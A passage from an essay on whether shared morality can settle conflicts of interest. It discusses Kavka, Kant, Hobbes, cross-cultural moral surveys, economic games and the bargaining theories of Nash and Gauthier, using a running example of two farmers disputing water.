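Whiff and Poof have no conflict of interest, since each number in the table is the outcome's value for both of them. Two outcomes satisfy act utilitarianism, and it does not specify which one they should aim for. It does not direct them away from the best outcome, because they would also have satisfied it by both pushing. Parfit discussed a similar case and thought this fault less serious than the one in common-sense morality.

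Regan's solution was to build cooperation into the theory. Each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the cooperators' best plan, given how everyone else will behave. If Whiff and Poof are both cooperators, they both push. If Poof has decided for other reasons not to push, *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that Whiff should recognise that Poof is unavailable to cooperate and make the best of it by not pushing either. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward makes a similar complaint about act utilitarianism. He argues that altruists who each ask "what should I do?" often achieve less than altruists who ask "what should we do?", and concludes that utilitarians should count both kinds of reason as fundamental.

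Whiff and Poof could solve their problem with a short conversation. With thousands of agents, most of the work is finding out who is willing to cooperate, and they would still have to do this even if they shared a morality.

### One aim and limited time to think

Whiff and Poof agree on which outcome is best. People who share a single moral aim can disagree even about that if they have limited time to work out the consequences. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a formal model of this for both human and artificial reasoners. A reasoner chooses a breadth (how many separate people and relationships to keep track of) and a depth (how many steps ahead to follow the effects of an act). Both draw on the same fixed amount of effort. In the simplest version of the formula for effort, doubling the breadth cuts the depth by at least half.

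Their worked example concerns an online community with two extremists, two moderates and one member who connects the two camps. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. Sanctions cause resentment, which takes time to produce a backlash. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three members scores −0.088 and sanctioning only the extremists scores −0.297, so the wider sanction looks better. At ten steps the scores are −0.715 and −0.581, so the narrower sanction is better, and it remains better over an unlimited period. Two moderators with the same facts and the same idea of welfare would therefore give opposite orders if one looked two steps ahead and the other looked ten. A third moderator, who saved effort by treating the extremists and the connector as one group, could not choose the narrower sanction however far ahead he looked.

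Kanwal and colleagues infer that lasting moral disagreement need not come from different values. Their example shows that this is possible, but they built it with known rules of cause and effect, and we can't tell from it how many real disagreements are of this kind. Comparing notes may not settle the two moderators' disagreement, because someone who can think only two steps ahead cannot check a ten-step calculation and has to decide whether to trust the person who made it. That decision is harder if that person benefits from the calculation.

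### Kavka's angels

James Madison remarked that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Kavka (1995) disagreed in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*. The angels he imagines are conscientious but fallible. Even when they hold the same principles, they may disagree about how widely a principle applies or what it implies in a particular case. The two farmers might both accept that water should go first to whoever needs it most. In a drought, both are sincere, but one believes that his cattle will die within a week, while the other believes that he is exaggerating and that her children will fall ill. Even if they settle the facts, they may disagree about whether saving the herd matters more than preventing the illness. Each then has a moral reason to take control of the sluice.

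The angels could compromise, but Kavka thought that a society of compromisers would not last if an uncompromiser appeared, someone who would settle a dispute only on his own terms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each angel, judging by his own moral convictions, values getting his way at 10, a compromise at 6, an unsettled dispute at 2 and giving way completely at 0. A compromiser gets 6 when he meets another compromiser and 0 when he meets an uncompromiser. An uncompromiser gets 10 when he meets a compromiser and 2 when he meets another uncompromiser, so he does better whoever he meets. Kavka assumed that people tend to adopt dispositions that work, and added that successful angels may gain control over how newcomers are educated. Uncompromisers would therefore spread until every dispute was left unsettled.

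He adapted this contest from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which has suckers and cheats in these roles. He also included avengers, the equivalent of Dawkins's grudgers, who compromise with anybody except a person who has previously refused to compromise with them. Suppose that every pair of angels has ten disputes. Two avengers get 60 each. When an uncompromiser meets an avenger, the uncompromiser wins the first dispute, but the avenger refuses to compromise in the other nine. The uncompromiser gets 28 in total and the avenger gets 18, slightly less than the 20 that an uncompromiser gets from another uncompromiser. So a lone avenger among uncompromisers does worse than they do, but on these numbers avengers start to do better than uncompromisers once they make up about 6 per cent of the population. If each pair had only two disputes, they never would.

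Kavka accepted that a population could settle into either pattern and might even switch between them over the very long run. Even in the better pattern, though, compromise survives among angels because avengers retaliate against those who refuse it.

A government could impose that burden more reliably. According to Kavka, an angel who dislikes part of a settlement can accept it more easily if he knows that the government will hold his opponents to the parts he likes. Critics suggested that angels could get the same assurance by promising in advance to obey an arbitrator. Kavka replied that angels who care about something more than agreement and promise-keeping will either decline to promise or break the promise when what they care about is at risk. And if the arbitrator can force them to obey, he is a government.

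### Could good people do without a state?

Brennan and Freiman (2022) think that Kavka gets his conclusion by letting his angels misbehave. In their version of a story by the philosopher G. A. Cohen about friends on a camping trip, nobody is in charge, the campers follow useful rules, everyone does a fair share, and anyone in need gets help. Then one camper demands proof that the others will do their part, and the group gives two people sharp sticks and collects goods to pay them. Factions form and compete for the sticks. The camp now resembles a state, and Brennan and Freiman observe that only distrust and bad behaviour made a state seem necessary. They don't say that anarchism would work for actual people.

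Rawls argued that even people with a strong sense of justice would need enforcement, because each is willing to contribute to a common project only if the others will. Brennan and Freiman propose a contract instead. An organiser needs $100,000 and asks a thousand people for $100 each. If she raises too little, she returns each person's money plus $10. Someone who expects the project to fail therefore expects to gain $10 by signing up. Someone whose $100 will make the difference also gains, provided the project is worth more than that to him. The scheme is weaker when a person expects the others to reach the target without him, since he could then keep his money and still benefit. Brennan and Freiman reply that people with a sense of justice don't want to benefit without contributing. They add that a state needs trust too, because a citizen who votes carefully has no guarantee that others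 will.

Brennan and Freiman make two replies to Kavka. First, good people would be horrified to see that their stubbornness was about to force everyone else to set up an armed authority, and they would back down. Second, if they did not back down, a state would give them something new to fight over, because whoever controlled it could impose their convictions on the rest. If the losing side in an election would accept the result peacefully, it could have accepted a vote held without a state, and if it wouldn't, the state has not solved the problem. Brennan and Freiman admit that this is speculative, but so is Kavka's case, and they think that if the two cases are equally strong, we should favor the side that threatens nobody.

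The two sides mean different things by a good person. Kavka's angels do what they sincerely judge to be right, while Brennan and Freiman expect good people to care more about peaceful settlement than about getting their own moral way. Suppose the downstream farmer becomes convinced that the dam will burst and drown a village, but honest arbitrators examine it and rule that it is safe. A conscientious person could accept the ruling or open the sluice at night. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a short blog post against Kavka, allows that angels might need a state in bizarre circumstances, such as when most people have come to believe, through no fault of their own, that everyone else is a mass murderer. But a disagreement about whether a dam is safe is not bizarre. Brennan and Freiman need to explain when a good person should obey a decision she thinks disastrous, and angels may disagree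 about that too.

The same farmer is a problem for Kavka's argument, since prison might not deter someone who thinks she is saving a village, though a state could still post guards at the sluice. It is still disputed whether anyone should have a monopoly on force to use against sincere dissenters, and whether the people who held it would end up being just as stubborn. Brennan and Freiman don't object to rules or arbitrators. They agree with Kavka that good people would need procedures for settling disputes, and so concede that sharing a morality would not be enough.

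### Kant on good people and devils

In §44 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant argued that even good people need a state, because however well-disposed they are, they can never be secure against violence from one another while each does what seems right to him. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* interprets this as an argument about rights that holds "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be", although it sounds like a prediction that good people will fight.

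According to this argument, three things are missing where there is no public authority. Suppose the upstream farmer fences off an unclaimed spring. He has given his neighbour a new duty to keep out, although she never agreed to it and he has no more authority to make rules for her than she has for him. Suppose also that he has guard dogs and she has none. He may choose to leave her orchard alone, but she has no assurance that he will continue to do so. Even if she is virtuous, she is not obliged to assume that he is, so Kant thought she had no enforceable duty to respect his property until he gave her that assurance. Finally, if they disagree about where the boundary runs, neither is bound by the other's opinion. A legislature, an executive and a court would supply the missing authority, assurance and binding judgment. A private arbitrator would not, on this account, because either farmer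 could withdraw as soon as their own aims changed.

If the upstream farmer is reliably kind, Kant's argument does not show that his neighbour is in danger, only that she keeps her orchard because he allows it. This is close to Pettit's complaint about domination, and anarchists can say the same about a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant answers that force used to stop one person from interfering with another protects freedom rather than reducing it. That answer covers a state that uses its force only for this purpose.

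In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that even a "nation of devils" could set up a working state, as long as they were rational. He was answering people who said that human beings were too selfish for a republic, which could work only for angels. Every devil wants laws to protect him but would secretly like to be exempt from them. The constitution must therefore make their selfish aims check one another, so that each behaves in public as though he had no bad intentions. Kant thought that good laws would improve people's morals, and that it was a mistake to wait for morals to improve before making such laws.

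Together, the two claims imply that good character is neither enough for a secure peace nor strictly required, since good people still need courts and bad people can have them. But the support for each claim is very different. The claim about good people follows from Kant's account of what a right is, so anyone who accepts that account has to take it seriously. The claim about devils concerns what a clever constitution can achieve, and Kant said only that the problem must have a solution. The judges and gaolers would also be devils, and would be as keen as the others to make exceptions for themselves.

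## Do people come to share a morality, and does it restrain them?

Philosophers stipulated that Ana and Ben, Kavka's angels and Kant's good people share a morality. Actual people may not share one, and those who do may ignore it when following it would hurt their interests. The evidence on both points comes mainly from surveys, old ethnographies and small games played for money.

### How much do people agree?

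The boldest claim that people share a morality comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They picked seven kinds of behaviour that people should praise if the theory is true: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess. They then searched 3,460 paragraphs from ethnographers' writing about ethics in 60 societies for signs that people thought each behaviour good or bad. Of the 962 signs they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated, though other paragraphs showed that they also approved of respecting property.

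These results count heavily against the idea that moral codes vary without limit. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to another 196 societies. It used a computer to count words associated with each of the seven, and again found most of the seven in most societies. Word counts are cruder evidence, because an ethnographer can write a lot about loyalty without establishing how much people valued it.

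The figure of 961 out of 962 covers only the paragraphs that revealed an attitude. The coders found evidence of approval for respecting property in 90 per cent of societies, for helping kin in 78 per cent and for dividing disputed goods in only 15 per cent. The last figure is low partly because the coders excluded sharing in general, and people may have approved of a behaviour without an ethnographer recording it. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, warns that databases of coded ethnographies often have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples. Curry and colleagues reduced the sampling problem by using a random sample drawn from every region of the world.

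Whether the seven rules can resolve conflicts of interest depends more on what they require than on how many societies have them. Several are agent-relative, meaning that they require each person to favour their own family or group. The coders' instructions gave siding with your family in a dispute, avenging a relative's death and going to war for your group as examples of cooperation. Two clans who both believe that a man must avenge his brother share a morality, and that is why they have a feud. Other rules favour the strong. On this theory, displays of bravery and deference let rivals find out who would win without fighting. One way to divide a disputed good is in proportion to bargaining power, which produces equal shares only when the parties are equally strong and so would favour the upstream farmer.

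The study did not measure how strongly people held each rule, or which rule took priority when two conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family above group and others did the reverse. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the study, gives an example of such a difference within a single tradition. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, said a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

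People may also choose whichever rule benefits them. In another comment, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. The farmers could do the same. He could appeal to prior possession and she to fair division, and both rules have wide support.

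Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries to study how far people's concern extends beyond their own circle. Each respondent divided a hypothetical $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. In some questions, one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour or person of the same religion or ethnicity, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In another, one was a compatriot and the other could be from anywhere in the world. On average, respondents gave the more distant person 37 per cent of the money. About 27 per cent of respondents split it equally, and 6 per cent always gave everything to the closer person.

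We can use these shares to work out how much weight a giver puts on each recipient's good. Economists often assume that the benefit of money is logarithmic, so that an extra dollar does less good the more someone has. If so, the best split is proportional to those weights. Someone who gives a friend $630 and a stranger $370 is treating the stranger's good as worth 370/630, or about 59 per cent, of the friend's.

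Interviewers told half the respondents to do what they thought was morally right. This lowered the closer person's average share by only 0.6 percentage points, so most people who favoured their own side apparently thought they should. They may still be moral universalists who think everyone should favour their own side, but that is the rule that caused trouble between Ana and Ben.

The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia, but a respondent's country explained only 8.4 per cent of the variation in answers. Some of the rest is measurement error, but people clearly disagree about what strangers are owed within countries as well as between them.

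Respondents could not keep any of the money, so the survey shows how they weigh other people against one another, but not how they would treat a stranger at their own expense. The question about foreigners has a further problem, because an impartial person might still give a compatriot more. *How to properly measure moral universalism*, a critique of an earlier American survey with a similar design, suggests that some people may do this to equalise the benefit each recipient gets from the money.

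Philosophers have had more time than most to think about morality, and they still disagree about which moral theory is right. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. Of those who responded, 37.0 per cent chose virtue ethics, which begins with good character, 32.1 per cent chose deontology, which begins with duties and limits on how we may treat people, and 30.6 per cent chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and no theory was the sole choice of more than a quarter of them.

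They agreed more about particular cases. Asked about a runaway trolley, 63 per cent would divert it from five people towards one, and 13 per cent would not. Asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, 56 per cent opposed it and 22 per cent did not. People with different theories can therefore reach the same verdict, which may be enough to settle a practical dispute. But fewer than a quarter of the philosophers completed the survey, the questions came mostly from English-language philosophy, and answers from a single year cannot show whether philosophers are moving closer together. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

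### Would more reflection bring people together?

A believer in moral convergence can reply that nobody has reflected for long enough. The philosophers Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this reply in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which discusses a distant future where artificial intelligence has far surpassed human thinking and made people enormously rich. They think it unlikely that most people with power would then discover the correct moral view and act on it. Their standard is demanding, because they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even modest moral errors could waste most of it.

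They suspect that people now agree more about means than about ends. People with very different ideals all value health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology, each group could pursue its ideal directly, and the ideals might have little in common. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might aim for undifferentiated bliss. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants might see little value in that, because a blissful creature might hardly want anything.

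Agreement can also be a response to pressure. In 1890, after the United States government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have not yet done much moral reflection, so their views may be close only because they have not had the chance to diverge. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

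People may not come to share a morality or act on it, whether or not moral truths exist. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people would avoid learning them or would not want to act on them. If they don't, people who start with different values and different ideas about how to reflect have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion they would earn annually at a 5 per cent return.

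Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. A minority might find the right moral view and bargain with everyone else. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a much larger scale, most people might want a fairly ordinary utopia and take the Milky Way, while a group of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach. Both sides would get nearly everything they want. Such trades work best when people want different things. Two groups that want the same resources to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

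Threats could ruin this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with the correct morality may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to those who make them. If bad things count for more than good things, even a small amount of resources spent on carrying out threats could wipe out most of the value of the future.

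The point about means and ends is good, but it applies best when resources are plentiful. The two farmers are quarrelling because they want the same means, water, and there is not enough of it. Agreeing that water is valuable does not help them, and neither would agreeing about the purpose of life. But they need far less agreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for. They can accept that six people should not go thirsty without settling which experiences are the best possible.

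The comparison with walkers is also less persuasive because it assumes that nothing draws the walkers in the same direction. If the arguments for one moral view are much better than those for the others, longer reflection should bring people closer to agreement, as it usually does in arithmetic. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is possible, and even recommend acting mostly as though broad convergence could happen, because they think more is at stake if it can.

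As for trade, they leave the problem of compliance to future technology, which they think could make contracts unbreakable. Until such contracts exist, Annie may drop her litter when Bob isn't looking. They also say that the terms of any bargain depend on the parties' power and the disagreement point, and that trade is less likely to produce a good future if only a few people hold power. Their hope therefore depends on power being widely distributed as well as on moral progress.

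### Can people manage without agreeing?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think it is a mistake to count on people coming to share a morality. Most of them work at the AI company Google DeepMind, and their question is how AI systems should behave among people with different values. But they base their answer on a general account of how human societies hold together.

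Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians found they could replace and still have a consistent geometry. Leibo and colleagues think a theory of social life can likewise do without convergence. They would treat deep disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together anyway.

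Leibo and colleagues argue that people rely on conventions, norms and institutions. Traffic laws, for example, let strangers use the same road even though they are going to different places. A person who loses a lawsuit may obey the judge without agreeing with the ruling, because she thinks the procedure is legitimate, because the state would force her, because the system generally suits her, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues also want authority spread over many centres, so that no group becomes strong enough to endanger the rest. They borrow from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large and colourful quilt.

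Their evidence is that many disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. This is weak evidence against the axiom itself, which concerns ideal conditions that no society has met. It is much better evidence against relying on the axiom in practice, because the farmers need to guard the sluice even while they are not perfectly rational.

It is less clear that Leibo and colleagues have found an alternative to a shared morality. They concede that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely held norms about procedure, and on a general condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these norms as products of history that people defend for practical reasons. But a norm that nearly everybody accepts, and that applies to everybody, can act as a shared morality whatever its origin. The downstream farmer might obey a judge she thinks mistaken because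 she believes everyone ought to obey judges, in which case her morality restrains her, or because she fears the bailiffs, in which case power does. Both motives can exist in the same society, so explaining what keeps the peace requires knowing which one makes people comply.

One of Leibo and colleagues' own examples shows why institutions cannot be neutral about everything. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the federal government forced unwilling communities to comply. Someone who wanted only to avoid conflict might have left those communities alone. We can justify the intervention only with a moral claim that the segregationists rejected. Leibo and colleagues can say that it protected a society in which different groups live together as equals, but that is also a moral claim. Good procedures reduce how much people have to agree about,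 but somebody must still decide what the procedures will enforce.

### Do people act on what they believe?

A shared belief restrains people only if they act on it. Ethics professors are an obvious group to study because they spend their careers on moral argument. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 of them with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked all three groups about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, answering students' emails, giving to charity and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against direct evidence of their behavior.

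The ethicists had stricter opinions on some of these matters, but they did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of them. In the most striking case, 60 per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors from other departments. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the differences between the groups on this question were too small to be statistically reliable.

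This suggests that a career spent studying ethics adds little to whatever restraint educated people already have, though even that is uncertain because people who choose to study ethics may differ from their colleagues to begin with. The finding does not show that morality has no effect on behaviour, because the other professors had consciences too.

An experiment avoids this problem, because the researchers decide who studies what. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99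 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while among the others it stayed at 52 per cent. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second.

The same researchers later found a similar fall, from 51 to 42 per cent, among 113 students whose class had discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and no fall among 226 students who had not taken the class. This study was weaker because the comparison group came from outside the classes. The economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2023) followed students for three years after a talk on how meat affects the climate and health. Those who heard the talk reduced their meat purchases by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of returning to old habits. Some may have done so for their own health, so their restraint wasn't necessarily moral.

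Meat is a useful test because farm animals cannot retaliate or refuse to cooperate. Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral progress has often happened because mistreated people spoke up for themselves, as in the campaigns against slavery and for the vote, but animals cannot do this. If students buy less meat after an ethics class, they are not doing it out of fear of what the animals might do. But the class in the first experiment removed only about one in seven of the larger meat purchases.

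Arguments for giving have had mixed results. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Christopher McVey found that a story about a person in need raised donations, while a philosophical argument did not. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would raise donations. Participants had a chance of winning $10 and said how much of it they would give to charity. Those who read no argument gave $2.58 on average, and those who read the winning entry, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, gave $3.98. This is a large increase from a few minutes' reading, but the argument had been selected through a contest, and participants were giving away a prize they had not yet won, which is easier than giving away wages.

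### Goodwill and the power to refuse

Economists use the dictator game to see what people give when nobody can make them. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. In *Dictator Games* (2011), Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers. On average, dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, and about 17 per cent gave half.

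In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, leaving both players with nothing. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from this game and found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders refused about 16 per cent of offers. The power to refuse seems to raise the offer to the weaker player by about 12 percentage points.

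We can't simply attribute the 28 per cent to conscience and the other 12 to counter-power, because each game mixes the two motives. The two averages also come from different experiments, with different players and sums of money. That matters less, because Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1994) ran both games themselves and also found higher offers when the other player could refuse.

A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who knew this could offer almost nothing. Responders have real power because many of them will give up money to punish an offer they find insulting. Suppose that with $10 to divide, they always accept $4 but refuse $2 half the time. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6, while one who offers $2 keeps $8 half the time, or $4 on average. A fair-minded proposer might offer $4 anyway, but a selfish one will offer it only because responders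 have a sense of fairness and will act on it at their own expense. The extra 12 points therefore can't be credited to power alone.

The dictator's 28 per cent is not a pure measure of concern for the other player either. Someone who has just received free money from a researcher, and can only give some of it away or keep it all, may feel that the researcher expects a gift. John List (2007) tested this in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* by changing the options. In his basic version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When they could also take up to a dollar from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything, and when they could take up to five dollars, 10 per cent did. The option to take made keeping everything look decent by comparison. If giving came from a stable concern for the other player's welfare, it should not have fallen so much.

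But List also ran a version in which both players had earned their money. About two-thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took, though they could have taken the other player's earnings without penalty. People seem more reluctant to take what belongs to someone else than eager to share what is their own. That fits the ethnographies, where respect for property was the most common of the seven rules. This reluctance would also give the downstream farmer some protection for water that her neighbour already regards as hers, but would do little to get her a larger share.

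A dictator in these games makes one small decision about one stranger. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave players more power by letting them decide how much everyone in a group earned. A leader could benefit the group, or take more for himself in a way that left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options. In the second, with 240, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is consistent with the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin's view that power corrupts even good people.

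Governing a country is very different from leading three or four strangers in a laboratory, and leaders outside the laboratory have reputations to consider. The followers in these experiments couldn't dismiss a leader or refuse what they were given, so the results show how leaders behave without counter-power, but not how much counter-power would have improved their behavior.

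## Can self-interested parties of similar power agree on moral rules?

The followers in Bendahan's experiments had no way to hurt a bad leader. Contractarians start with people who can hurt one another and assume no goodwill between them. They then ask how much of morality such people would still have reason to accept.

### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes based his case for peace on people's rough equality. Some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but not by enough to be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. The upstream farmer may be twice his neighbour's size, but she could attack him in his sleep or get her cousins to help her. Since nobody is safe, even people content with what they have get a reason to strike first. Nobody farms or builds much if a neighbour may seize the results. Fear of death and the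 wish for a comfortable life therefore give everyone a reason to seek peace. Hobbes proposed that each person give up the right to do whatever he likes, provided others do too, and keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself.

Hobbes argued that even if people are unequal, they still think themselves equal and will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to treat them as equals. This argument no longer holds once the weaker party realises how weak it is.

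Agreeing to peace is easier than keeping it. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, models Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma in which each person chooses whether to disarm. Hobbes raises this difficulty through a character he calls the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole knows that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but he asks why he should keep one when he would gain by breaking it.

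Hobbes replied that a man who breaks his word and profits was lucky, and that we should judge his choice by what he could reasonably have expected. He added that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join a group only if its members misjudge him, and he can't sensibly rely on their mistakes to stay alive.

In the farm example, the upstream farmer gains 15 by drawing extra water at night. If his neighbour finds out and abandons the dam, he gets 40 a year instead of 70. Suppose he would lose ten years of cooperation, or 300 in all. Cheating is then in his interest only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 20. The chance will usually be higher, but the Foole claimed only that cheating is sometimes in a person's interest. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* suggests that even if the Foole is a straw man, he closely resembles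 Hobbes, since both reason from self-interest. Hobbes wanted a sovereign who would punish cheats, so that cheating would be in their interest less often.

### When rules of justice are any use

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that justice is useful only under certain conditions. We wouldn't need property if everything we wanted were as plentiful as air, or if we cared about strangers as much as about ourselves. In a famine or a shipwreck, people stop respecting property because respecting it would no longer keep them alive. Justice is useful between these extremes, when goods are scarce but not desperately so and people are selfish but not completely so. Hume also thought that the parties must be able to make one another feel their resentment, which leaves out anyone too weak to do so. Rawls later called such conditions the circumstances of justice.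 The two farmers meet them because water is short, the dam would benefit both, and either could wreck it.

Hume did not think that an actual contract in the distant past could bind anyone now, because our ancestors' consent is not ours. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly objected that imaginary contracts are not agreements at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some contractarians answer that the contract is a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires. But then they must show that rational people would settle on particular terms and have reason to keep to them.

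### What the farmers would agree to

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule for settling terms. The parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If the upstream farm gets x of the dam's 100, the product is (x − 40)(100 − x). The product is 800 if the farms get 60 and 40 or 80 and 20, and it reaches its maximum of 900 if they get 70 and 30.

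Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The parties waste nothing. Two parties in identical positions get the same. The units we use to measure someone's benefit don't affect the result. If we rule out a division that the parties would not have chosen anyway, their choice stays the same.

*Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens 2020) gives a formula for the result when the parties value every unit equally. The upstream farm's share is half of (100 + its own fallback − its neighbour's fallback). If the upstream farm's fallback is 40 and its neighbour's is 0, the upstream farm gets 70 and its neighbour gets 30. If both fallbacks are 10, each farm gets 50. Only the fallbacks differ between the two cases, since both have the same dam, the same two people upstream and the same six downstream.

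Threats work the same way. If the upstream farmer could foul his neighbour's well and leave her at −20, the formula would give him 80 and her 20, even if he never carried out the threat. Her need also counts against her. Suppose her benefit from water rises with the square root of her share, so the first few units matter most. From the original starting point of (40, 0), Nash's rule then gives her 20 instead of 30, because she has more to fear from going without. A utilitarian would treat the same fact as a reason to give her more.

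Rawls's remark about threat advantage responded to a result of this kind. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), Richard Braithwaite imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who live within earshot of each other and have only the same hour free each evening. Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew, a trumpeter, has the opposite preference. Braithwaite calculated that Matthew should have 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. But tolerating noise is hardly a reason to deserve more evenings. Rawls thought we could not use bargaining theory to determine what is fair unless the bargaining began from a position we already had moral reason to accept.

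Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, sees no way to avoid the influence of power. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it, racing to control the first artificial general intelligence and with it the future. If each side has an even chance and victory is worth 100, each can expect 50. If they instead agreed to remove most of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, each side might be guaranteed 60. With unequal chances, the stronger side would get more. Tomasik regrets that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power" but thinks people should still make them. Rawls could agree with all of this, since he denied only that such a bargain shows what justice is.

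### Gauthier's starting point and bargaining rule

David Gauthier tried to answer both Rawls and the Foole without assuming that people care about one another. He outlined his theory in a 1983 lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist*, and set it out in full in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Rawls has people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are. Gauthier objected that this leaves nobody to bargain with, because everyone is in the same position and one person's choice can stand for all. His own bargainers know their talents and interests, but they choose rules for society before it has given anyone an advantage. He also assumes they are all perfectly rational, so none gains by being a better haggler.

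He also excluded whatever people had gained by making others worse off, a condition he adapted from John Locke. If the upstream farm gets 40 only because the farmer's sons chase his neighbour away from the stream with sticks, and each farm would otherwise draw water worth 10, bargaining starts from (10, 10). Gauthier excluded such gains because he thought people would not willingly keep an agreement that rewards coercion. In *Morals by Agreement* he imagined masters who free their slaves on the understanding that they will go on serving, so that the masters no longer have to whip them. The former slaves then see no reason to serve, because they no longer face the whip.

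If the upstream farmer's 40 comes only from geography, and he would use the same water with or without a neighbour, he has not gained by making her worse off, so the starting point is still (40, 0).

From there, Gauthier's bargainers use a rule he called minimax relative concession. Each party's possible gain is the most it could gain without leaving the other below the starting point. Its relative concession is the fraction of that possible gain it gives up. The parties should choose the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. From (40, 0), either farm could gain at most 60, so each gives up half of that, and they end with 70 and 30, as under Nash's rule.

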